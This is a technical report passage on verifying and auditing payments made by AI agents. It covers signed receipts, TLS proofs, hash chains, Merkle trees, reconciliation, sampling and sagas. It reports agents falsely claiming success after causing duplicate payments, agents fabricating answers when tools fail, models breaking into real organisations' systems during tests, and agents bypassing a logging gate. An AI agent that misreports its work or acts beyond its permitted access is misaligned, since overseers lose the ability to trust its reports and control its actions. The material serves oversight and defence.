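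Advice helped these models, but the result doesn't show that the advice has to come from a planner. In a separate test without language models, the planner and two sets of fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for either set of rules. Fixed rules would probably be enough for a firm with one kind of payment.

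The planner also had far more information than a real firm would. It received a complete list of ways the simulated provider might behave, including how future attempts could turn out. The tasks were synthetic and came from the same families used during development.

### When to hand over to a person

The gate should hand a payment over when no safe action can complete it in time. One example is when the provider doesn't accept keys or the key has expired, and the provider also can't give a final status and promises no limit on how long a request may take. It is too early to hand the payment over while a valid key still lets the gate resend it safely. The other 39 payments can continue either way, unless they depend on this one.

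A clerk can help only if they have information or powers that the agent lacks. LIMBO's simulated operator could see the true state of every failed write, but a real clerk has to ask the provider. The clerk should ask the provider either to confirm that the request has ended without a payment or to terminate it. It isn't enough for the provider to say that it can't find the payment. Supplier K can confirm that the money has arrived, but money that hasn't arrived may still be on its way.

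Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the requests sent, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For invoice 117, the gate would list the key and the time of the first attempt in the handover, and warn the clerk not to pay again until the provider has confirmed the outcome. It should mark the invoice as "unknown", because a colleague who found it marked "failed" might pay it by hand.

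Sometimes the firm can't wait to find out whether a payment went through. If K will stop deliveries at noon and a halt in production would cost €10,000, a manager may reasonably choose to risk paying €500 twice and ask for a refund later. The agent shouldn't make that choice itself unless the firm has authorised it to take such risks.

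## Receipts and audit logs as evidence

If the firm pays supplier K twice for invoice 117, it may have to convince K, the payment provider or a court that it paid twice. The firm's own records may satisfy its manager, but an outsider will ask whether the firm could have made them up.

### Four claims about one payment

1. The firm sent a request to pay K €500.
2. The provider received the request.
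3. The provider says that it paid K.
4. K received €500.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. The network can lose a request after the firm sends it, the provider can reject a request it has received, and K's bank can return a payment that the provider has reported as made.

| Evidence the firm holds | What it shows an outsider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reply that the firm saved | Nothing beyond the firm's word | All four claims |
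| A request signed by the firm | The firm's key signed this request | Whether the firm ever sent it |
| A reply signed by the provider, with a signature that also covers the request | The provider received this request and gave this reply | Whether the reply is true |
| A signed receipt for the payment | The provider says it paid K €500 | Whether K got the money |
| A TLS proof of the reply | The provider's server sent this reply | Whether the reply is true |
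| A hardware attestation | A known program produced the statement | Whether the program's input was true |
| A signed confirmation from K | K says it received €500 | Very little, since K has no reason to admit this falsely |

To establish the fourth claim, the firm needs confirmation from K or a comparison with an independent record, such as a bank's. Nothing the provider signs is enough by itself.

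### Ordinary replies and signed messages

The provider's replies travel over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys for encrypting messages and detecting changes. The firm can therefore be confident that a reply came from the provider. But because the firm has the same keys, it could have produced an identical reply itself, so a saved copy can't prove to anyone who doubts the firm that the provider sent it.

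A digital signature is better evidence, because only the holder of a private key can make it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), published as RFC 9421, defines a standard method for signing chosen parts of a web request or reply. The signature covers the body only if the signer also signs a header containing the body's digest. If the firm signed just the address and the time, someone could change €500 to €5,000 in the body without invalidating the signature. The firm should sign the command, the address, the digest of the body, the idempotency key and the time.

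The standard also allows message authentication codes, which both sides compute from a shared secret. These codes have the same weakness as TLS, since the firm could have computed the provider's code itself.

When the provider signs a reply, the signature should also cover the request, which RFC 9421 permits. A signed reply containing only "status: paid" would fit any payment, so the firm could present the reply for invoice 112 as proof that it had paid invoice 117.

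A good receipt can be understood without the original messages. For invoice 117, it would contain the digest of the request, the provider's payment number, K's account, the amount, the status and the time. The status needs a precise meaning, because "accepted" supports only the second claim, as does Railway's reply of `true` to meirelon.

Signatures can also become harder to rely on as they age. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that a signature may fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid. And if a thief steals the provider's signing key, any receipt could be a backdated forgery. The firm can protect its receipts by sending each one's digest to a timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the current time. A timestamp from before the theft shows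 that the thief didn't forge the receipt. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for preserving evidence about agents, builds on RFC 3161, the standard for such timestamps.

### How to prove what a server replied

If the provider doesn't sign its replies, the firm may still be able to prove what the provider's server sent. *DECO* (2019) describes a protocol that does this for any website running standard TLS, without special hardware or the website's cooperation. A verifier, such as the firm's auditor, holds part of the key during the connection so that the firm can't forge a reply.

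1. The firm and the auditor connect to the provider together, and each gets a share of the key that authenticates messages. To the provider, this looks like an ordinary connection from one client.
2. The two jointly compute an authenticated request for the status of invoice 117, without revealing their shares to each other. The firm sends it.
3. The server authenticates its reply with the full key. The firm gives the auditor a *commitment* to the encrypted reply, which is a value that fixes the reply without revealing it.
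4. The auditor reveals its share. The firm could now forge a reply, but it can't change the one it has committed to.
5. The firm proves to the auditor that the committed reply contains "paid" and "€500". It can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to keep its account balance private.

Step 3 must come before step 4. If the auditor revealed its share first, the firm could write its own reply, authenticate it with the full key and commit to that reply.

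TLSNotary, an open-source project, also divides the keys between the client and a verifier. The verifier can then sign what it has checked so that others can rely on it. But they have to trust the verifier not to conspire with the client, because the two together hold the full keys.

The verifier must take part while the connection is open, so the firm can't use this method on a reply it received last week. It can only connect again with the verifier and prove what the provider's server returns today.

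A TLS proof also can't show that the reply was true. If the provider's database wrongly lists K as paid, the firm can prove that the server sent "paid" even though K hasn't received the money.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. In *hardware attestation*, the processor computes a digest of the program's code and signs that digest with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. An outsider can then check that the digest matches the published code.

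If the provider issued receipts from such a protected area, an employee couldn't forge one by hand. But the program would still rely on outside messages. If one wrongly reported that K's bank had credited the €500, the program would issue a false receipt with a valid attestation.

The firm could also attest its own gate, which would let an outsider check that the gate was running an unmodified program that logs every request passing through it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a system for logging agents' actions, suggests this as future work. Someone might still steal an attestation key, or the agent might act through a route outside the protected area, such as another program that holds the payment provider's API key.

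### Why neither side can be sure of getting the other's evidence

The firm wants a signed receipt, and the provider wants a signed instruction, so that the firm can't later deny having ordered the payment. Whichever party signs first, the other can keep that signed document and withhold its own.

Adding more messages doesn't solve the problem. Both sides start without evidence that would convince an outsider, and both should have it by the end. Each message gives something new only to the side that receives it, so one side must get its evidence before the other does. The side that gets it first can then stop. A crash at that moment also leaves only one side with evidence, even if both are honest. Exchanging signatures in small pieces reduces the first side's advantage but doesn't remove it.

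Computer scientists call this the *fair exchange* problem. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner illustrate it with two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. They need a third party they both trust, who could, for example, collect both identity cards and then forward them.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol in which the third party acts only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can always force a fair and timely end to the exchange without the other's cooperation. If the invoice firm has one unanswered payment every five days, the third party would rarely have to act. But the payment provider would have to join the scheme, and the third party would guarantee only the exchange of signatures, so K could remain unpaid even if both sides had perfect evidence.

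Without such a scheme, the firm normally has to send its instruction first, because the provider won't pay without one. The firm therefore needs to create its own evidence before it sends anything.

### What the audit log should contain

An *audit log* is the sender's lasting record of what was proposed, approved, sent and answered. The gate should save the first part of this record with the idempotency key before it sends the request.

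| When the gate writes the record | What the record for invoice 117 contains |
|---|---|
| Before sending | Record number and time; the agent's proposal; the exact request and its digest; the idempotency key; the rules applied, their version and the result; who approved the payment, what the screen showed and the nonce; where the account number came from; who delegated the task; the versions of the agent and the gate |
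| After the reply, or after a timeout | Time; number of the attempt; the full reply or "no reply"; the provider's payment number; any signature or receipt |
| At each later check | Time; who or what checked; the source consulted; what it showed; the new status, such as "paid" or "unknown" |

Each check should add a record instead of changing an old one. If the gate overwrote "unknown" with "paid", nobody could later tell why it had waited before resending.

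Bindschaedler and colleagues use similar fields for the proposed action, the rules, the approval, the execution, the effects, and the origins of the data, code and authority. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the model's supplier may forbid logging it. Their "effects" field holds what came back, such as a reply or an error, rather than the agent's interpretation of it. This matters because agents often report success after causing a duplicate, as they did in Li's experiments. For a payment, however, "effects" is too strong a name, because the reply shows only what the provider reported.

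Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the rule check on a destructive action and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The researchers planted the failure and chose the searches themselves, so the benefit in a real investigation may be smaller.

### Hash chains

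A log in an ordinary database is weak evidence because an administrator can edit it unnoticed. A *hash chain* makes edits detectable by including the previous record's hash (another word for digest) when computing the next one:

*h*₁ = *H*(start value, record 1)
*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, record 2)
*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, record 3)

If someone changes the amount in record 2, *h*₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An administrator could recompute every hash from record 2 onwards, so an outsider needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change to detect it. *aiAuthZ* has a function that returns the latest hash so operators can store it elsewhere, for example in a public log or in storage that blocks deletion.

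A chained log is weakest at its end because the last record has no successor to reveal a change. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records, the chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last record.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

To prove that one record is in a hash chain, the firm may have to supply the digests of all the records after it. In a log of a million records, this could take 32 megabytes. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. With four records:

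```
h1 = H(record 1)    h2 = H(record 2)
h3 = H(record 3)    h4 = H(record 4)

a = H(h1, h2)       b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the firm supplies the record, *h*4, and *a*. The auditor computes *h*3 from the record, *b* from *h*3 and *h*4, and then the root from *a* and *b*. If the result equals the root the auditor already has, record 3 was in the log when the firm computed that root. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it reveals no other record's content.

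Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A million records fit in a tree with 20 levels of pairs, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor has the root for records 1 to 4, and the log now has eight records. The firm supplies *c*, the combined hash of records 5 to 8. If *H*(old root, *c*) equals the new root, the firm has only added records. When the old records don't exactly fill the left half of the new tree, the proof needs a few more hashes.

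### Publishing the root

These proofs are useful only if an outsider already has the root. If the firm emails the root to its auditor every evening, the auditor can detect any later change to the records it covers. Someone could still rewrite today's records before the next email, so publishing the root more often leaves less time for tampering.

The firm might also keep two logs, one that includes the second payment to K and one that doesn't, and send each log's root to a different auditor. Each log would pass every internal check. The auditors could discover the fraud only by comparing roots or by reading the root from the same public place.

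Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the Merkle roots on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. In their tests, the Merkle tree revealed every edit, deletion and reordering, including at the last record. Two versions of the same log went undetected until the system compared them with published roots. They argue that blockchains are most useful when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. A firm and its payment provider already have a contract, so they can name a timestamping service in it.

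### What a tamper-evident log costs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-based log for clients who don't trust the log's operator and auditors who regularly demand proofs. It handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes. The path through the tree alone would have been 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes each, so the proof evidently contained more than the path.

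The full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the abstract describes them as overhead. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the system also prepared and signed a blockchain transaction. Either delay is negligible for a payment.

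The researchers estimated that publishing a root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The invoice firm would write 240 records a day, three for each of its 80 requests, so 100 records would take several working hours to accumulate. That leaves plenty of time for tampering. Publishing a root every hour would be better, and would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network.

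### An intact log can be incomplete or false

A tamper-evident log protects only the entries it contains. If an agent pays a supplier by a route that avoids the gate, the log has no record of the payment and still passes every check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs kept by an agent's harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none of them, whereas a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

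The paper also proves that, in general, an auditor can't certify from a firm's submitted records that it followed its rules. Suppose two firms submit identical records, but one has also made a forbidden payment and left it out. Their signatures, hash chains and published roots are the same, so the auditor can't distinguish the firms and can't certify either. Proving a violation is much easier. One authenticated payment to supplier M is enough if a complete list of permissions shows that nobody authorised it.

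To show that nothing is missing, the firm needs a record it doesn't control. The payment provider could number its receipts for each customer, so a firm holding receipts 1 to 40 and 42 would have to explain number 41. The provider would also have to confirm the latest number, because otherwise the firm could hide the last few receipts. This works only if the provider is honest and no payment goes through another provider.

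An entry can be false when it is first written. If the agent reads €5,000 on an invoice for €500, the log will preserve the wrong amount. The firm should therefore keep the original invoice, or at least its digest, along with what the agent extracted from it. An attacker who takes over the gate at noon can also add invented approvals that form a valid chain. Records from before noon remain protected if the firm had already published their root, but nobody should trust the later ones.

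### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

Invoices from self-employed suppliers contain personal data, such as names and bank accounts. The GDPR sometimes entitles people to have their data erased, with exceptions that include records a company must keep by law. But simply deleting a record would make it impossible to recompute the chain.

The usual solution is to build the chain from digests of the content and store the content itself separately, encrypted. *aiAuthZ* erases old encrypted content but keeps the row that records the decision, and it records the erasure in the chain. An auditor can still verify, for example, that the gate allowed a payment at 10:04, but not who received it.

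Encrypted backups may survive the deletion, so the firm also has to destroy the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each record's key from a batch key, which they derive from a master secret. Destroying only the record's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. The firm can avoid this by encrypting each record with a separate random key, but it then has many more keys to protect.

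The digests that remain can also reveal personal data. Someone who knows every detail of a payment except the supplier's ten-digit account number can compute the digest for all ten billion possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the firm should include a long random number when it computes the digest, and destroy that number along with the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the firm's retention policy.

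### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

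artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers companies that use them. Both groups must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that use such systems keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

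In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

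The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, so the firm would keep its log for its own protection. Six months would be too short if a supplier can dispute a payment a year later.

### Transparency services and agent receipts at the IETF

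The IETF, which develops internet standards, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. The RFC describes a *transparency service*, an organisation that keeps an append-only log of other people's signed statements. An issuer submits a statement, and the service checks it against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify this receipt without contacting the service.

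In this architecture, a "receipt" proves that a statement is in the log. A companion IETF specification defines how to encode the inclusion and consistency proofs in receipts. If the payment provider registered the statement "we paid K €500", the firm would hold the provider's signed statement and the service's proof of registration. Neither would prove that K had the money. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers but "holds them accountable".

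RFC 9943 covers only software supply chains, though its authors say the design can handle other kinds of statement. A standard API for the services it describes was still a draft in May 2026, when Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) published the tenth revision of *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*.

Work on receipts for agents' actions is at an earlier stage. Several individuals have submitted competing drafts. The IETF has not endorsed them, and they expire after six months unless renewed. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts the transparency architecture to records of what an agent "was recorded as doing" at a controlled boundary. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a signed record of whether a policy allowed a tool call. In *Agent Action Receipts*, Sahu (2026)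 names at least six other drafts and acknowledges that signing records, chaining them and verifying them offline are not new ideas.

A signed record from the firm's own gate would help an auditor check the firm's decisions, but it couldn't show that the payment provider received the request. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) comes closer to providing that evidence, because the caller can countersign the record signed by the agent that carries out the call. If the payment provider signed such a record and the firm countersigned it, each could show that the other had agreed to the same account of the call. The caller's signature is optional, however, and one side still has to sign first.

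## How unwanted effects are detected afterwards

To detect that supplier K has received €500 twice, someone has to compare the effects the firm intended with those that occurred. A receipt doesn't alert anyone to the duplicate, even if both the firm and the payment provider have signed it. The approvals and the audit log show that the firm intended to make one payment of €500 to one account for invoice 117. Evidence of what occurred has to come from elsewhere, such as the firm's bank.

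*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes this comparison exact. Before an action runs, the application lists every lasting change it approves, and EffectMatch compares that list with the changes that occurred. In the paper's example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database, and a database rule automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. The command returns a success status and the invoice is correctly marked as paid, so the extra change can be found only from a complete list of changes.

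The agent must not write the list of approved effects or the list of confirmed effects, because if it misread €500 as €5,000, it would enter €5,000 in both. EffectMatch therefore takes the first list from the application and the second from the database.

On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with wrong results and kept all 36 fault-free ones. On a larger set of 206 tasks, it kept all 618 fault-free runs, while a workflow that discarded its changes after any tool error lost 21 of them. The researchers planted the faults, and the approved results for the larger set came from earlier fault-free runs. A firm would have to write the list of approved effects for each kind of action.

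### Satisfied, violated and undetermined

A comparison also needs a verdict for cases the evidence doesn't yet settle. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the standard definition. A rule is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, *violated* if every continuation breaks it, and *undetermined* otherwise.

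If the rule "no supplier receives two credits for one invoice" has no time limit, a check can detect a violation but can never confirm that the rule was satisfied, because a second credit could still arrive. The rule "a confirmation follows this payment" has the opposite problem. A check can confirm that it was satisfied, but can never establish a violation while the confirmation could still arrive. With a deadline, a check can reach either verdict for both rules.

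These definitions assume that the monitor receives every relevant event. If the bank's statement may be incomplete, a payment missing from it stays undetermined even after the deadline.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Agents often report success after a failure, as they did after causing duplicates in Li's experiments. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which failed. The agent claimed to have completed the action in 45% of the failed airline tasks but only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks help, but telecom was the only setting that had them, and it may differ in other ways.

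Having a second language model read the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the effects. When Advani let each method flag 10% of the conversations, the best language model found 13% of the false reports of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict of both kinds of detector in about 20–25% of cases.

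A success reply from the service may be wrong. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success reply and finished without checking the order's status. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking reduced wrong final claims by Qwen and DeepSeek models but made no difference for a GPT model.

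### Six sources of evidence

The table rates the sources that the invoice firm could use.

| Source | Delay | Coverage | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state back from the provider | Seconds, plus any lag in the provider's records | Only the records the firm asks for | Good if the gate asks, poor if the agent asks and reports the answer |
| Provider notifications | Usually short, but sometimes days | The kinds of event the provider announces | Good if the agent can't delete or forge them |
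| Account statement | Until the next morning, in this example | Every movement on that account, including payments that bypassed the gate | High |
| Provider's log of requests | Depends on the provider | Requests made with the firm's keys, but not always their effects | High if the agent's key can't change the log |
| Complaints | Days to months, or never | Harm that someone notices and reports | High |
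| Decoys | Short, once something touches them | Only misuse that touches a decoy | High if the agent can't recognise them |

A read-back has to check the details of an effect as well as its existence. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* notes that a check that only looks for an invoice record will pass one with a missing amount. In its tests at the highest fault level, reading the state back before retrying cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another, with 25 runs per method.

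Notifications can report events that happen long after the first reply. Stripe sends them when a customer's bank confirms a payment or the customer disputes a charge. According to Hookdeck's *Stripe webhooks*, notifications can arrive twice or out of order, and Stripe retries failed deliveries for up to three days. The online shop platform Fourthwall warns in its *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices* that some notifications may never arrive, and advises customers to fetch the data periodically as well.

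Complaints are a slow way to detect unwanted effects because the people affected may not notice them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

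A decoy is a record or account that no legitimate task uses. The firm could add a fictitious supplier to its records, with a bank account that belongs to the firm, and raise an alarm on any attempt to pay that supplier. This would produce few false alarms, but it would never catch a thief who only raises the amounts on real invoices. A decoy token that raises an alarm when used might have warned PocketOS, but only if the agent had found it before the real one.

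### When the evidence is incomplete

A read-back can also fail silently. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then presents as "the records". If the payment provider's list stopped at 25 without warning, 15 of the day's 40 payments would look missing.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of everything, up to 691 times too large. Their system, SilentGuard, catches this with extra queries whose results must add up. Applied to the invoice firm's payments, the check would be:

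payments to K + payments to everyone else = all payments

On an ordinary day, the counts might be 1 + 39 = 40. If the provider ignores the filter, each query returns 40, and since 40 + 40 isn't 40, the software can detect that the answer is unreliable.

Without this check, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a planted fault. Warning the agent that the check had failed lowered the rate only to 70.1%. Withholding the value lowered it to 1.7%, mostly because SilentGuard left the question unanswered. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

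A language model given the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but also 13.9% of the fault-free ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured a similar problem in agents themselves. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. In some of those trials with no planted fault, the agents were reacting to real errors in the test environment.

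Checking an agent's answer against the data it received doesn't reveal missing data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with planted tool faults, and 17.3% of the runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. A monitor that compared answers with the tools' outputs reduced this to 10.8%. For truncated or otherwise degraded data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

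An early version of the monitor relied on a language model's judgement alone. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The later version checks figures with code where it can and lets the agent revise its answer after a veto.

### Reconciling one day's payments

*Reconciliation* compares the firm's records with an independent record of the effects. On Monday the gate requested 40 payments totalling €20,000. At 8:00 on Tuesday, the firm downloads Monday's bank statement, which also has 40 debits totalling €20,000 but contains several errors.

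Suppose the provider copies each invoice number and idempotency key into the bank reference. The firm's software works through the payments in four steps.

1. It matches payments to debits by invoice number and key, and finds debits for 37 payments. It then compares amounts and accounts. One €500 payment went to an account that the clerk hadn't approved, so the software marks it as *altered*.
2. It looks for further debits with an invoice number it has already matched. Invoice 117 has a second debit of €500, a *duplicate*.
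3. It tries to match the other three payments by amount and payee. One fits a debit whose reference the bank cut short, and a clerk confirms the match. If the cleaning company had two €500 bills that day, the software couldn't tell which one the debit belonged to.
4. It sorts the rest. Two €500 payments, for invoices 131 and 140, have no debit and are *missing*. One €500 debit to supplier M has no payment request and is *unexplained*.

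The firm requires each approved payment to have caused exactly one debit by the end of Tuesday, for the approved amount and to the approved account. Every debit must also belong to an approved payment.

| Group | Verdict on Tuesday at 8:00 | Verdict on Wednesday at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 payments with one correct debit | Undetermined, because a second debit could still come on Tuesday | Satisfied |
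| Invoice 117, duplicate | Violated | Violated |
| The altered payment | Violated | Violated |
| Invoice 131, missing | Undetermined | Satisfied, because the debit is on Tuesday's statement |
| Invoice 140, missing | Undetermined | Violated, because the deadline has passed |
| Debit to supplier M, unexplained | Undetermined | Violated, because the firm found no approval for it |

The gate had sent the payment for invoice 131 at 17:50, after the bank's cut-off, so the bank booked it a day late. If the firm had taken the payment's absence on Tuesday morning as proof that it had failed, and had paid again under a new key, the supplier would have received €1,000.

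Wednesday's verdict on invoice 140 means only that the payment missed its deadline. It may still be waiting at the provider, so the firm needs a final status before anyone pays again. The 36 correct payments also have to stay in the comparison on later days, because otherwise a second debit on Thursday would look unexplained.

Both debits for invoice 117 carry the same key, and the gate logged only one request, which suggests that the provider or the bank made an error. If the keys differed, the firm would first look for a second request of its own. For supplier M, it should look for a payment made by hand, a route around the gate or a stolen API key.

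### Checking a random sample

Software can compare every payment with the statement at little cost. Checking whether the goods arrived and the invoice was genuine takes a person, so the firm may check only a sample. If a share *p* of payments is faulty and a clerk checks *n* at random, the chance of missing every fault is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has probability *p* of finding a fault, *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, the chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%, so a clerk who makes that many has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At ten checks a day, this takes 30 working days.

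If the clerk finds nothing, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its payments are faulty. But 1% of the 5,000 payments it makes in 125 working days is still 50 payments, or €25,000.

Detecting rare faults takes far larger samples. If one payment in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer would have to check 2,995 payments for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. If only one of the 5,000 payments is fraudulent, a sample of 299 has about a 6% chance of including it. In Anthropic's review, six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. A random sample of 299 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of about 55,000 would have had a 95% chance.

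The formula also assumes that the clerk recognises every fault in the sample. If the clerk recognises only half of them, *p* falls to 0.5% in the formula and the firm needs 598 checks. A fraudster who forges the delivery note as well as the invoice may pass every check, however large the sample. An attacker who can find out which payments the clerk will check can leave those alone. The firm should therefore draw the sample after the payments have gone out, keep the selection away from the agent, and check every large payment and every new account separately.

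### Whether detection comes in time

Suppose the provider accepts a cancellation for a time *W* after the action. The firm detects the error after *D*, and needs a further *R* to investigate and get a cancellation to the provider. The cancellation arrives at *D* + *R*, so it works only if

*D* + *R* < *W*

If the evidence appears after a lag λ and the firm checks it at intervals of *I*, detection can take up to λ + *I*. To be sure of acting in time, the firm therefore needs

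λ + *I* + *R* < *W*

Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its API. As meirelon found, a deleted volume stays on the list during that time, so a program that checked the list would not detect the deletion until the data was permanently gone. Railway's email with a link to restore the volume is better evidence of a deletion.

If someone reads that inbox every morning and needs two hours to respond, the worst case is 24 + 2 = 26 hours, well within the limit. If nobody reads it at weekends, an email that arrives just after Friday's check waits 72 hours, until Monday, but the deletion becomes permanent on Sunday.

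The same condition applies to payments. If the provider's records lag by five minutes, the firm checks them every 30 minutes and a clerk needs 15 minutes to respond, the total is 50 minutes. That is fast enough if the provider holds each payment for an hour. If an instant payment becomes final after ten seconds, the clerk is far too late. An automatic check could work only if it received the evidence and cancelled the payment within those ten seconds, and if the provider accepts cancellations of instant payments. If it doesn't, *W* is zero and the firm has to catch the error at the gate. Later detection can still shorten an attack and reduce the loss from further payments.

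## Holding back, compensating and rolling back actions

If a check finds a wrong payment after the provider's cancellation period has ended, the firm can only compensate, for example by getting the supplier to send money back. A firm that plans ahead can do better by holding an action until its checks have finished, making the action provisional, or preparing a compensation before it acts.

### Sagas

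A database usually groups the steps of a task into a *transaction*. Either all the steps take effect or none do, and other users see no intermediate results. This works badly for tasks that take hours, because other users may have to wait and one failure can undo hours of work. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* as an alternative. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* explains that a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation that can undo its side effects.

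Paying invoice 117 could be a saga with four steps.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve €500 of the day's budget | Return €500 to the budget |
| 2. Pay supplier K €500 | Cancel the payment, or get K to refund it |
| 3. Mark the invoice as paid in the accounts | Mark it as open again |
| 4. Email K a payment notice | None; the firm can only send a correction |

If a step fails, the saga compensates for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. If step 3 fails, the saga therefore first gets the refund from K and then returns the €500 to the budget. If it returned the €500 first, another payment could use the money before K had refunded it. If K then refused the refund, the two payments together might exceed the daily cap. The email has no compensation, so it comes last, when no other step can still fail.

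A saga gives weaker guarantees than a transaction because outsiders can see each step and act on it before the saga compensates for it. The method also works only if every compensation eventually succeeds and the software can determine which steps took effect. If a step's outcome is unknown, the firm has to find out what happened before it compensates for anything. Undoing earlier steps isn't always sensible either. If the accounting system is down for ten minutes, the firm should retry step 3 instead of asking K for a refund.

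### Keeping an action provisional

With *try-confirm-cancel*, a provider splits one action into three commands. "Try" reserves what the customer wants, "confirm" makes the action final, and "cancel" releases the reservation. Cancelling a reservation is usually easier than compensating for a completed sale, because no money has moved. But this works only if the provider offers all three commands, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web APIs, mail servers and file systems don't.

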